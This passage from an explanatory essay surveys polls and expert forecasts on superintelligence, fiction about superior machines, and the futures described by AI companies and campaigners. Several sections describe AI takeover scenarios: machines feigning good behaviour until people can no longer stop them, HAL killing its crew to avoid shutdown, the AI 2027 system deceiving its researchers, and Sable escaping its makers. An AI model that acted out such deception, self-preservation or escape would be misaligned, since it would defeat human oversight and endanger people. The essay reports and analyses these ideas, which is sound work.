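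The questionnaire itself probably explains more. It had no "not sure" option, so people with no opinion had to pick a side. "Somewhat likely", the easiest choice, was the most common answer on every item. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, and five predictions that point in different directions all scored between 53% and 64%. The prediction that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence" also combines two claims, so someone who was sure of the improvement but unsure about the rest might well have said it was likely.

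If only the "very likely" answers are counted, the two groups of Americans, 22% and 25%, need not overlap at all. The American results also move closer to the Swedish ones, with a quarter of Americans thinking it very likely that AI would escape human control and a third of Swedes saying outright that it would. The 63% figure reflects a much weaker commitment, and headlines that quote it as what Americans believe overstate the result.

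Far fewer people agreed with a stronger claim. In YouGov's June 2026 poll, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. The claim comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the poll didn't name. Opinion may have shifted a little in the seven months between the polls, but it's unlikely that most of the people who foresaw the destruction of humanity had changed their minds. The difference probably comes mostly from the wording, since people can think a disaster somewhat likely without agreeing that it is certain.

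### How soon

Some polls find that people expect advanced AI very soon. The earliest dates come from the 2023 AIMS survey, in which the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI, asked Americans when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would be created. The institute didn't define the terms because it wanted to record what people understood by them. The median answer was two years for AGI and five years for each of the other two.

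Those answers put AGI in 2025, and human-level AI and superintelligence in 2028. Respondents apparently thought AGI was the least advanced of the three, although many people use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean the same thing. Someone who had just discovered ChatGPT may have thought "general" was a fair description of a program that would talk about anything. Human-level AI and superintelligence may share a date because people expected an intelligence explosion, or just as easily because they didn't distinguish between the two. Without a definition of AGI, nobody can say whether the forecast for 2025 came true.

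Asking when something will be created also encourages people to assume that it will be. This may partly explain why the typical American in this survey expected superintelligence within five years, while two thirds of Swedes, who had an explicit option to say no, thought uncontrollable superintelligence would never come.

In other polls, people expect later dates. The research company Public First found that 55% of Americans believed AI would reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost unchanged from 56% a year earlier. They expected it to be significantly more intelligent than humans by the end of the 2040s. Public First's British respondents expected human-level AGI to arrive, on average, between 2030 and 2039.

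*High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 GovAI report on American attitudes to AI, reports how likely 2,000 Americans thought it was that such intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents were told that it would exist when machines could do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human", excluding jobs that law or custom reserves for people, such as serving on a jury. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

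To get a single date, Zhang and Dafoe fitted a smooth curve through each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average crossed 50% in 2026. For AI researchers surveyed in 2016, the same procedure gave 2061.

In December 2026, machines don't meet the definition. Much economically relevant work is physical, and no machine can clean a hotel room, dress a patient and mend a boiler better than an ordinary person can. Computer work is a closer call, because Zhang and Dafoe's standard is the median human, who can't draw up a floor plan or write a program at all. Today's AI is probably better than the median human on a large share of computer tasks, even though the best AI agents still did worse than paid professionals on most of the freelance projects described in the previous section.

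That doesn't make the public wrong, because a forecast of even odds is compatible with either result, but it doesn't show much foresight either. People who have no idea often say "fifty-fifty", and anyone who said that about the earliest date offered, which was ten years away, was in effect predicting something soon. The answers look a little like such guesses, since the median for 2028 was exactly 50% among the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering, who had the most reason to hold a view. Still, the public's date has turned out to be a better guide to office work than it must have seemed in 2019, when it was 35 years earlier than the researchers' date.

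Zhang and Dafoe considered whether that gap came from the definitions, since the researchers had to imagine machines that beat all humans at all tasks. They thought not, because the gap seemed too large and because a 2017 pilot survey with another definition had also produced early dates, with a median probability of 44% by 2027. Neither reason is convincing now. In the 2023 survey of researchers, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years, about twice the gap that Zhang and Dafoe wanted to explain. And the pilot's definition described machines that could do things as successfully as "the average human", again a much lower standard than beating everyone. The public may well have been more optimistic about the technology than researchers, but these surveys don't show by how much.

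### What experts have expected

Experts were once far more doubtful than the public is now. Organisers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research asked participants when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41% said never, and another 41% said in more than fifty years. Müller and Bostrom recovered these unpublished results before running their own survey in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

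Researchers invited 549 people from four groups to take a survey: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Of these, 170 replied. The researchers asked by what year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that a machine could match a typical human in most professions, assuming no major disruption to science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

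The averages were much later, with 2081 for the 50% point, because a few people gave dates centuries away and nobody could give one in the past. Response rates also varied, from 65% of the people at the AGI conferences to 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. This made little difference to the date, since every group's median for the 50% point fell between 2040 and 2050, but it made a large difference to the estimate for superintelligence. The AGI group gave a median probability of 90% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of reaching the human level, while the most cited authors gave 50%. The overall figure of 75% that Bostrom's book made well known therefore depends on how many people from each group replied.

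The main dates from these surveys are easier to compare with the definitions beside them:

| Who answered | What machines must do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2016 | All tasks, better than all humans | 2061 |
| American public, 2018 (GovAI) | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median human | 2026 |
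| AI researchers, 2023 | All tasks, better and more cheaply than humans | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Make every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |

The two rows about all tasks allow the fairest comparison over time. Between 2016 and 2023, the researchers' predicted date moved fourteen years earlier. ChatGPT was released in between, and it seems to have changed expert opinion more than the share of Britons who said never. In 2023, the researchers also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027.

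Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", whenever people are asked. Their own median was 27 years away, and the 2023 researchers' date for AI doing all tasks was 24 years away, so both fit the pattern. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that tracks the accuracy of people's predictions, have since broken it. Fors Connolly and colleagues report that by April 2025 the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was 2031, only six years ahead. That is nearer to the American public's 2018 estimate than to any of the researchers' estimates.

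## How stories picture machines superior to humans

Some stories about living alongside superior machines are much older than computers. In the *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BC, the disabled god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens who can think and speak, and they help him at his forge. In another Greek legend, he makes Talos, a bronze giant that patrols Crete and throws boulders at invaders. Medieval Europeans were warier of such machines. Roger Bacon and other scholars were said to have built bronze heads that could answer any question, and these tales end with the head's destruction, sometimes by someone who distrusts it.

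Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal trace this history in *The automaton chronicles* (2018) and find a conflict that still runs through stories about AI. People want machines that can do everything humans can do and more, which takes a mind, but they also want the machines to keep serving them. Cave and Dihal describe this as a desire for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

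### Butler's successors

Samuel Butler imagined machines whose status rose along with their capacity. He was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand in June 1863, when *The Press* of Christchurch printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he had signed "Cellarius". In it, Butler applied Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machines. He argued that they had gone from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than any animal had evolved, because people kept and improved whatever was useful to them. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which he thought would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. Butler concluded that people were building their own successors and would in time find themselves "the inferior race".

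Butler's machines never rebel. Humans become to them what horses and dogs are to humans, and are probably better off for it, because the machines need people to feed, repair and build them. That dependence is the weakest part of the argument, since Butler admits that machines might one day reproduce without help and that people have every interest in making them do so. After that, the machines would have no reason to be kind. His comparison isn't very comforting either, because his well-treated animals include cattle and sheep, and he claims that meat-eating has, on balance, made animals happier.

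Butler's letter is partly a joke, and it ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He argues that if people say this is impossible, they prove that they are already enslaved. But people can depend on something without obeying it, as city dwellers depend on sewers. Butler later expanded the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Turing mentioned in 1951 when he predicted that machines would take control.

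### Čapek's two disasters

Revolt is the main theme of Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which premiered in Prague in 1921 and introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. In the play, a factory makes artificial people out of organic material. When American workers smash the Robots that have replaced them, other people give the Robots guns to fight back. Governments then buy Robots as soldiers, and many wars follow.

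Meanwhile, women stop having babies. The factory's scientist, Dr Gall, can only suggest that people have become superfluous. Universities petition for limits on Robot production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering Robots. Asked whether anyone has demanded a complete halt, Gall replies that people would stone anyone who did, because having Robots do the work is so convenient.

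Then the Robots seize the weapons, radio stations, railways and ships. They outnumber humans by at least a thousand to one, but the managers still feel safe because they hold the only instructions for making more Robots and plan to use them to bargain. The managers don't know that Helena, the general manager's wife, has just burned the instructions, hoping to end production.

So humanity is already dying out when the revolt begins, and would have disappeared even if every Robot had stayed obedient. Later films mostly kept the revolt and a motive like that of Radius, a Robot with a better brain than any human's, who announces, "I want to be master over people." They gave less attention to the shareholders, which might have disappointed Čapek. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* records his complaint, after a public discussion of the play in London, that critics had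 focused too much on the Robots when he was "much more interested in men".

### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts what people imagine about AI into four pairs. Each pair contains a hope and a fear, and the same technology could bring about either.

The hope for immortality is paired with the fear of inhumanity, the fear that people who outlive their natural span will lose their identity in the process. In the film *Transcendence* (2014), colleagues upload the mind of a dying AI researcher to a computer. The upload cures the sick but also links them to itself, and the researcher's friends disagree about whether it is still him.

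Stories pair ease, or freedom from work, with obsolescence. The robots in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) have a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Almost anything worth doing carries some risk, so the robots stop people from doing it and use medicine to make them happy with having nothing to do.

The hope of gratification comes with the fear of alienation, in which people no longer need one another. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, then learns that it is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them.

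Stories pair dominance, or power over others, with a machine uprising. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States puts a computer in charge of its nuclear weapons. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and ends war, which its makers wanted, but does so by threatening everyone with the missiles.

Cave and Dihal think control links the hope and the fear in each pair, because the hope lasts only while people stay in control, and people fear the outcome when they don't. But "control" means something different in each of these plots. Colossus's makers can't switch it off. Williamson's robots faithfully follow instructions that are themselves the problem. The man in *Her* could stop at any time but doesn't want to.

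### Stories that don't fit

*Golem XIV*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, is hard to place in any of the four pairs. Its title character is a supercomputer that lectures humans on their failings. Lem's official site, Lem.pl, describes the machine's "inexplicable departure from the human world". The book's two supercomputers are indifferent to people who don't threaten them, and bring neither immortality nor annihilation. A reviewer for Cannonball Read (2021) had once read that superintelligence would bring one or the other, and had wondered why it would bother with either. Lem explains on Lem.pl that he had come to think a brain could exist without a personality, and Golem regards imitating a personality as a constraint on its mind.

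In Lem's book, people lose all control over Golem, but it does not rise up against them. The book hurts because humans turn out not to be worth conquering. Cave and Dihal's work comes closest to this in a lecture where Dihal says that the qualities a machine would need to fulfil people's hopes would also let it choose not to, but even that makes Golem sound like a disobedient servant.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are harder to fit into the four pairs of hopes and fears. Vastly superior machines called Minds run a civilisation in which people live for centuries, needn't work and can have almost anything they want. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which came out of four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018, calls the novels the most sustained fictional picture of a society governed by benevolent AI. Banks's humans have given up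 control and still get what they hoped for. The fear of losing control is arguably still there, since the hero of *Consider Phlebas* (1987) fights the Culture because machines run it. But he and the Culture's citizens disagree about whether control matters for its own sake or only as a way to get a good life, and sorting stories into hopes and fears can't settle that.

### Two kinds of takeover

The best-known machine takeover is in the *Terminator* films. Skynet, a defence network, becomes self-aware and immediately turns on humanity. Its armed robots hunt the survivors, who fight back for years. AI researchers who worry about a takeover usually imagine instead a machine that harms people without hating them, because they obstruct its goals. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who shared this view, compared such a machine to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who doesn't hate ants but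 will still flood an anthill that is in the way.

| | The usual film | The researchers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Hatred, or self-defence | A goal that takes no account of people |
| Means | Armed robots | Whatever works, perhaps an engineered disease |
| Length | Years of war | Quick success or quick failure |
| Ending | People usually win | If it succeeds, people get no second try |
| What to look out for | Hostility, weapons, a moment of awakening | Great ability combined with goals that nobody has checked |

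The Royal Society gives several reasons why film-makers favour robots that fight humans. Film and television need bodies on screen, and a robot played by an actor is easy to identify with. Stories also need conflict, and a takeover that succeeded within hours would provide little of it. Studios also choose films that resemble earlier successes. Bostrom uses the term "good story bias" for the broader tendency to treat scenarios as likely because they would make a good plot.

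Some films show dangerous machines without a war. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 kills most of its crew because it believes that their plan to switch it off would endanger the mission. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot escapes by winning a man's trust. Both films are closer to what researchers describe than *The Terminator* is.

Someone who has learned from films what a dangerous machine looks like may find a polite chatbot with no body reassuring. In the researchers' version, politeness is little evidence of safety, because a machine with other goals would have good reason to behave well while people could still stop it. That makes the researchers' warning hard for ordinary people to check, since they can't judge the danger by looking and have to trust specialists' tests. This argument doesn't show how likely such a takeover is.

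Both versions also leave out the slow route in Butler and Čapek, where people hand over one task after another because it is convenient. People may lose control so gradually that nothing looks like a takeover.

### Machines as gods and saviours

Some writers have made the superior machine a god. In Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect the computers of 96 billion planets and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies that there is one now. When a man leaps for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. In Isaac Asimov's kinder story "The Last Question" (1956), a computer serves people well and in effect becomes God.

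Scholars of religion have found similar patterns in books that their authors meant as science. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, an article in the journal *Zygon*, summarise Geraci's theory of what he calls "Apocalyptic AI". It concerns Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who both predicted that machines would match human minds and then quickly surpass them. Geraci argues that their predictions borrow the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation:

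1. The world divides in two, into mind and body, or software and hardware.
2. People are stuck on the wrong side, with brains that learn slowly and bodies that die.
3. A glorious new world of computation will replace this one. Moravec calls it the "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil writes of the universe "waking up".
4. People can enter it by uploading their minds into machines.

The order of events is also similar. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the old world ends and the New Jerusalem appears. In Apocalyptic AI, technology first creates a paradise on Earth and then eliminates biological life.

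The theory fits Kurzweil and Moravec well, but it fits Bostrom less well because his 2014 book warns of an ending without promising anyone a place in what comes next. Beth Singler, another contributor to the *Zygon* symposium, covers both kinds of writer by arguing that anxiety lies behind both the hope and the despair. The predictions' resemblance to prophecy doesn't show that they are false, and the evidence for them has to be judged separately. The resemblance does help explain why some people found the idea attractive long before there was much evidence either way.

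Syed Mustafa Ali, also in the symposium, objects that Geraci's theory overlooks race and colonialism. The Royal Society's report makes a related suggestion. Colonial rulers justified their power by claiming to be more intelligent than the people they ruled, so the fear of a more intelligent machine may partly be a fear of being ruled in the same way. This would fit Butler, who wrote about "the inferior race" from a British colony, but his letter never compares machines to colonial rulers, and the suggestion is hard to test.

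### Outside the English-speaking world

Cave and Dihal's four pairs come from English-language Western stories, and other traditions may picture machines differently. The Royal Society contrasts Britain, where the Terminator is the usual picture of an intelligent machine, with Japan, where it is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. According to its report, Japanese fiction shows robots less often as servants and more often as friends or tools. The report's other examples are Astro Boy, the friendly hero of a manga that ran from 1952 to 1968, and Tetsujin-28, a giant remote-controlled robot.

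These examples show that Japanese audiences are comfortable with robots, but they reveal little about attitudes to superintelligence. Tetsujin-28 has no mind of its own, and Doraemon spends his time helping a schoolboy. *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) is more relevant. In it, a program that has become conscious asks a cyborg policewoman to merge with it, and she agrees. The program ends up as neither her servant nor her enemy, though one film can't represent the attitudes of a whole country.

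In the *Liezi*, an old Daoist text from China, a craftsman named Yan Shi shows King Mu a lifelike mechanical figure that sings and dances. When the figure winks at the king's concubines, the furious king wants to execute Yan Shi, who quickly takes it apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The king then marvels that human skill can rival the Creator's. In medieval European tales about bronze heads, the same sort of achievement is a sin of pride.

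The label "Western" is too broad, since Čapek was Czech and Lem was Polish. The Polish critic Antoni Smuszkiewicz noted in 1990 that robot revolts had become less prominent in Polish science fiction and survived longer as parody. He was more interested in stories in which robots endanger people without breaking their rules. The Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974) tells a similar story. Its robots set out to make people happy by removing whatever they think prevents happiness, including the desire to reproduce, and the population dies out.

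### Whether stories shape what people think

The Royal Society's report states that stories about AI affect public confidence, research funding and regulation. Its evidence is mostly about what the stories contain. For example, an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. This doesn't show what viewers learned or came to believe from the films, and the report calls for more research on the effects of such stories.

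*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a British survey of 1,078 members of an online panel. The 85% who had heard of AI were asked about the four hopes and four fears, which were not presented as pairs. They rated how likely each one was and how they felt about it on scales from 1 to 10. Ratings of 8 to 10 counted as "likely" or "excited", and ratings of 1 to 3 as "unlikely" or "concerned".

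| Hope or fear | Had heard of it | Thought it likely | Excited | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 48% | 29% | 13% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 35% | 8% | 51% |
| Dominance | 30% | 42% | 17% | 34% |
| Uprising | 44% | 30% | 7% | 45% |
| Gratification | 16% | 18% | 11% | 30% |
| Alienation | 20% | 18% | 8% | 51% |
| Immortality | 19% | 19% | 25% | 21% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 12% | 8% | 38% |

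The hope and the fear in each pair were about equally familiar, except for dominance and uprising. Two of the supposed hopes, dominance and gratification, worried more people than they excited. Cave and colleagues think this supports their view that each hope can turn into the fear paired with it. It could also mean that most people never hoped for these things. The statement for dominance was about "smarter weapons", which many people would dislike even if their own army had them.

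The wording causes other problems. The statement for uprising was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", so the 30% who thought it likely weren't necessarily expecting a rebellion. "AI might make our day-to-day lives easier" is a far more modest claim than "we could live forever", which probably explains much of the gap between how likely people thought ease and immortality were. Cave and colleagues admit that they accidentally included relationships and socialising in the statement about obsolescence, which they had meant to be mainly about jobs.

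The survey provides only indirect evidence about fiction's influence. When the researchers asked people to describe AI to a friend, 622 replied. A quarter of them mentioned robots, and one reply was just "scary robots". Films may have shaped these answers, but robots and AI also overlap in real life. Only 14 people mentioned fiction. The film they named most often, with six mentions, was Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the question contained its title. The low number doesn't show that fiction has little effect, since people can absorb ideas from films without naming them.

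More men (48%) than women (39%) had heard of the uprising story. Cave and colleagues suggest that this is because writers long aimed science fiction at boys. But men may also read more technology news, and the survey question covered anything people had heard "in the media or in conversation", which includes both fiction and news. The evidence that fiction shapes public opinion is therefore weak, and so is the suggestion that films explain why so many Swedes expect superintelligence. A better test would show a film to a random half of a large group and compare the two halves' views some weeks later.

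The evidence that stories have influenced particular scientists is clearer. Turing cited Butler, and Good advised readers of his 1965 paper to take science fiction seriously. A story that seems to be a warning can also inspire an inventor. Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964) is about a telephone network that becomes conscious and takes over the world, and Tim Berners-Lee has named it as one of his inspirations for the World Wide Web.

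## The futures that AI companies, researchers and campaigners describe

Non-fiction writers who describe life with superintelligence borrow from stories too. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, wanted to keep science fiction out of his essay but ended it with one of Banks's Culture novels anyway. Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and published the essay in October 2024. Like him, most of the writers who have described such a future in detail either build AI or want to stop others from building it. Their pictures fall roughly into five groups:

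| Picture | What the machine does | What people do all day | Who decides | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Speeds up science and makes most things cheap | Enjoy family, leisure and new kinds of work | Companies, democratic governments and the public | Developers make it safe and people share the gains |
| A servant | Pursues each user's aims, or solves set problems | Create, socialise and direct their AI | Users, within limits that companies set | It stays a servant, even as rivals compete |
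| Extinction | Pursues goals that nobody chose | Nothing, because they are dead | The machine | Nobody builds it |
| Tools only | Does hard tasks on request | Work much as now, with better tools | People, through their governments | Every country keeps to the same limits |
| Normal technology | Spreads slowly through workplaces | Supervise AI, among other jobs | The institutions that decide now | Those institutions adapt |

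The writers disagree about what the machines will be able to do as well as about whether people will like the result.

### Abundance

Amodei asks what could happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would plan experiments and direct laboratory robots or human assistants, as a professor directs students. His most detailed forecast is about biology:

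1. About one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology.
2. The same few people often make these discoveries, and many could have come years earlier, which suggests that talent is in short supply.
3. AI could supply that talent and raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.
4. Five to ten years at ten times the usual rate would bring 50 to 100 years of progress.

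Only the last step of Amodei's argument is arithmetic, and he calls the tenfold figure a guess. His example is CRISPR, which scientists knew about in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see could edit genes. That delay may show a shortage of clever people, or that biology first needed other tools and data, so the example doesn't settle whether the figure is right. Amodei does see limits to what intelligence can speed up. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells take time to grow and patients take time to recover.

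People in this future play video games, swim, talk to friends and spend years on difficult projects that a machine could do better. Amodei finds the economic question harder. While AI can do only 90% of a job, people can earn more by doing the other 10%. But he expects AI eventually to become so cheap and capable that this stops working. One replacement he mentions is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In another, AI systems run a capitalist economy and give people resources based on their judgment of what is worth rewarding, which Amodei says should ultimately derive from human values.

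He wants democracies to make the larger political decisions. A coalition of them would get ahead in AI, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and offer a share of the benefits to countries that join. This requires companies and governments to cooperate closely, and the coalition to stay democratic while it holds an enormous military advantage.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes a similar future more briefly. In *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, he thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", a phrase that Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, put in the headline. That could mean anything from 2030 to the late 2030s. Altman (2025) went further in a blog post called *The Gentle Singularity*. If people built the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, he suggested, those robots could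 mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories to make more robots. Yet people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and "swim in lakes". (Both chief executives seem to think of swimming when they imagine having nothing urgent to do.)

Altman doesn't expect people to stop working. He wrote that future jobs might look fake to us, but that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think the same of ours. In a July 2026 interview, he said that people would be busier in a world with superintelligence, according to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary. In another 2026 post, quoted by The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want." This statement of preference doesn't explain why employers would keep paying people once machines could do the work better and more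 cheaply.

Sam Altman's post *The Gentle Singularity* proposes a two-stage plan. Developers first solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably act on what people really want in the long run. They then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country has too much of it. The plan depends on the first stage, which nobody has completed. *Thanks For the Memos*, a reply to the post, objects that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be.

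In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a handful of companies will hold power by controlling superintelligence, or people will hold it in a decentralised way. He prefers the second and wants democratic processes, not just AI companies, to settle the key decisions. Humans hold power in both cases, and he leaves out the possibility that machines will.

### What the two chief executives changed by late 2026

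By the end of November 2026, that possibility was central to Altman's argument. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. In a passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This changes the 2025 plan, in which solving alignment was enough to start spreading superintelligence widely.

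Altman's view on stopping superintelligence also changed. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because even a global surveillance regime might fail. As recently as July 2026, according to 茄子, Altman called authoritarian control of AI the biggest current risk and said that trading freedom for safety had always been a net loss in the long run. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that by December Altman was saying governments would need to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Altman found this hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

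OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the actual next words a geometric average probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. Perplexity can be used to compare models, but no point on the scale represents human intelligence, so the score alone can't show how far a machine is ahead of people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

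Altman's dates are harder to follow than his policy. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started". In February 2026 he expected early versions of true superintelligence within a couple of years (Fortune, 2026). In July he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) disputed that claim. By December, Sanders reports, he was describing humanity as "on the eve of the singularity", which seems to be an earlier stage than the one he described in July. "Singularity" has no agreed threshold, so none of these statements can be checked.

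Amodei changed his emphasis more than his opinion. His next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out in January 2026 and warned that AI would "test who we are as a species" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). The blogger thezvi wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay was entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before, and *Machines of Loving Grace* begins by explaining why he usually talks about risks. By the autumn he was also proposing laws to slow the most advanced AI development.

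### A superintelligence that serves

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants everyone to have their own superintelligence. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he describes an assistant that knows its user well, understands their goals and helps achieve them, probably through glasses that can see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. People would spend less time on office software and more time creating things and being with others. By contrast, he claims, his rivals want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live on handouts.

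In Zuckerberg's picture, each user decides what their assistant does, but users can want incompatible things. If one person's assistant is trying to win a custody case or a war and another person's is trying to prevent that, somebody has to set rules for both. Users could also lose some control over their own decisions, because an adviser that is far cleverer than its client and always present can shape what the client wants. A company that earns most of its money from advertising would own that adviser. Zuckerberg acknowledges new safety concerns, but his essay doesn't address this one.

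Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, wants to limit what superintelligence can do. In November 2025 he announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which would work "in service of" people and humanity, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. His essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* favours systems for particular problems, such as diagnosing disease or finding cleaner sources of energy, over one unlimited system with great autonomy. Human experts would set the problems and decide what to do with the answers.

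Much of this falls short of Bostrom's definition, since each system would excel in only one field. That may be the plan's main strength, because a system that is superb at diagnosis but has no other skills has few ways to take over anything. But the plan works only if Microsoft keeps to its limits while competitors build more general systems that customers may prefer. Suleyman also predicted in February 2026 that AI would completely automate white-collar work within a year to 18 months, Fortune reported. That deadline falls between February and August 2027, so his prediction, unlike most claims in this field, can soon be tested.

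### Extinction, and a scenario with two endings

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, think that none of these futures would last. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can't choose precisely what the AI they train ends up wanting, so a superintelligence would pursue goals that nobody intended. In their view, everyone would die, either because people were in the way or because the AI could use the materials they depend on. The next section covers the argument that people couldn't stop a superintelligence.

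The book also tells a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it and causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict that events will happen this way. They compare the problem to playing chess against a far stronger program, where you can predict who will win but not the moves. The comparison shows that a forecast can be reliable without a detailed plot, but not that people and a superintelligence would be opponents, or that the contest would be as simple as chess, where both sides start with equal pieces and can see the whole board.

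*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, sets out a scenario month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, while China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. In late 2027, researchers find evidence that the newest system is deceiving them. A small committee then has to choose between slowing down and keeping the lead.

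If the committee carries on, the AI behaves well until robots can run the economy without people, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. If the committee slows down, its researchers rebuild the system so they can read its reasoning, and people become rich without having to work. Even then, a few officials and executives control the superintelligence, which is close to what Altman and Zuckerberg say they want to avoid. Kokotajlo's group doesn't recommend this happy ending as a plan.

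The scenario's detail makes it persuasive, but each added step makes the full story less likely. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has only about an 11% chance of happening as written (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). This is a good reason not to treat 2027 as a deadline, though it doesn't count much against the general danger, since other routes could lead to the same outcome. By November 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate to around 2030. That was before METR measured a speed-up in AI development at Anthropic in late 2026 that resembles the early part of the scenario.

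### Powerful tools and normal technology

Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants the benefits of AI without superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system can safely be very strong in one or two of these. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins very well, but it does only that, and only when a scientist runs it. A system that was very strong in all three could replace people and eventually compete with them, as a successor species would.

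Aguirre would therefore stop before that point, mainly by limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a single system. People would go on working, doing research and governing themselves, with much better tools. The plan's weak point is the distinction between a tool and an agent. A program that gives good advice about any task can often be turned into one that carries out the task by letting it act on its own advice. By late 2026 companies were already selling general systems that worked unsupervised for hours, so the line he wants to draw now falls among products that people already use.

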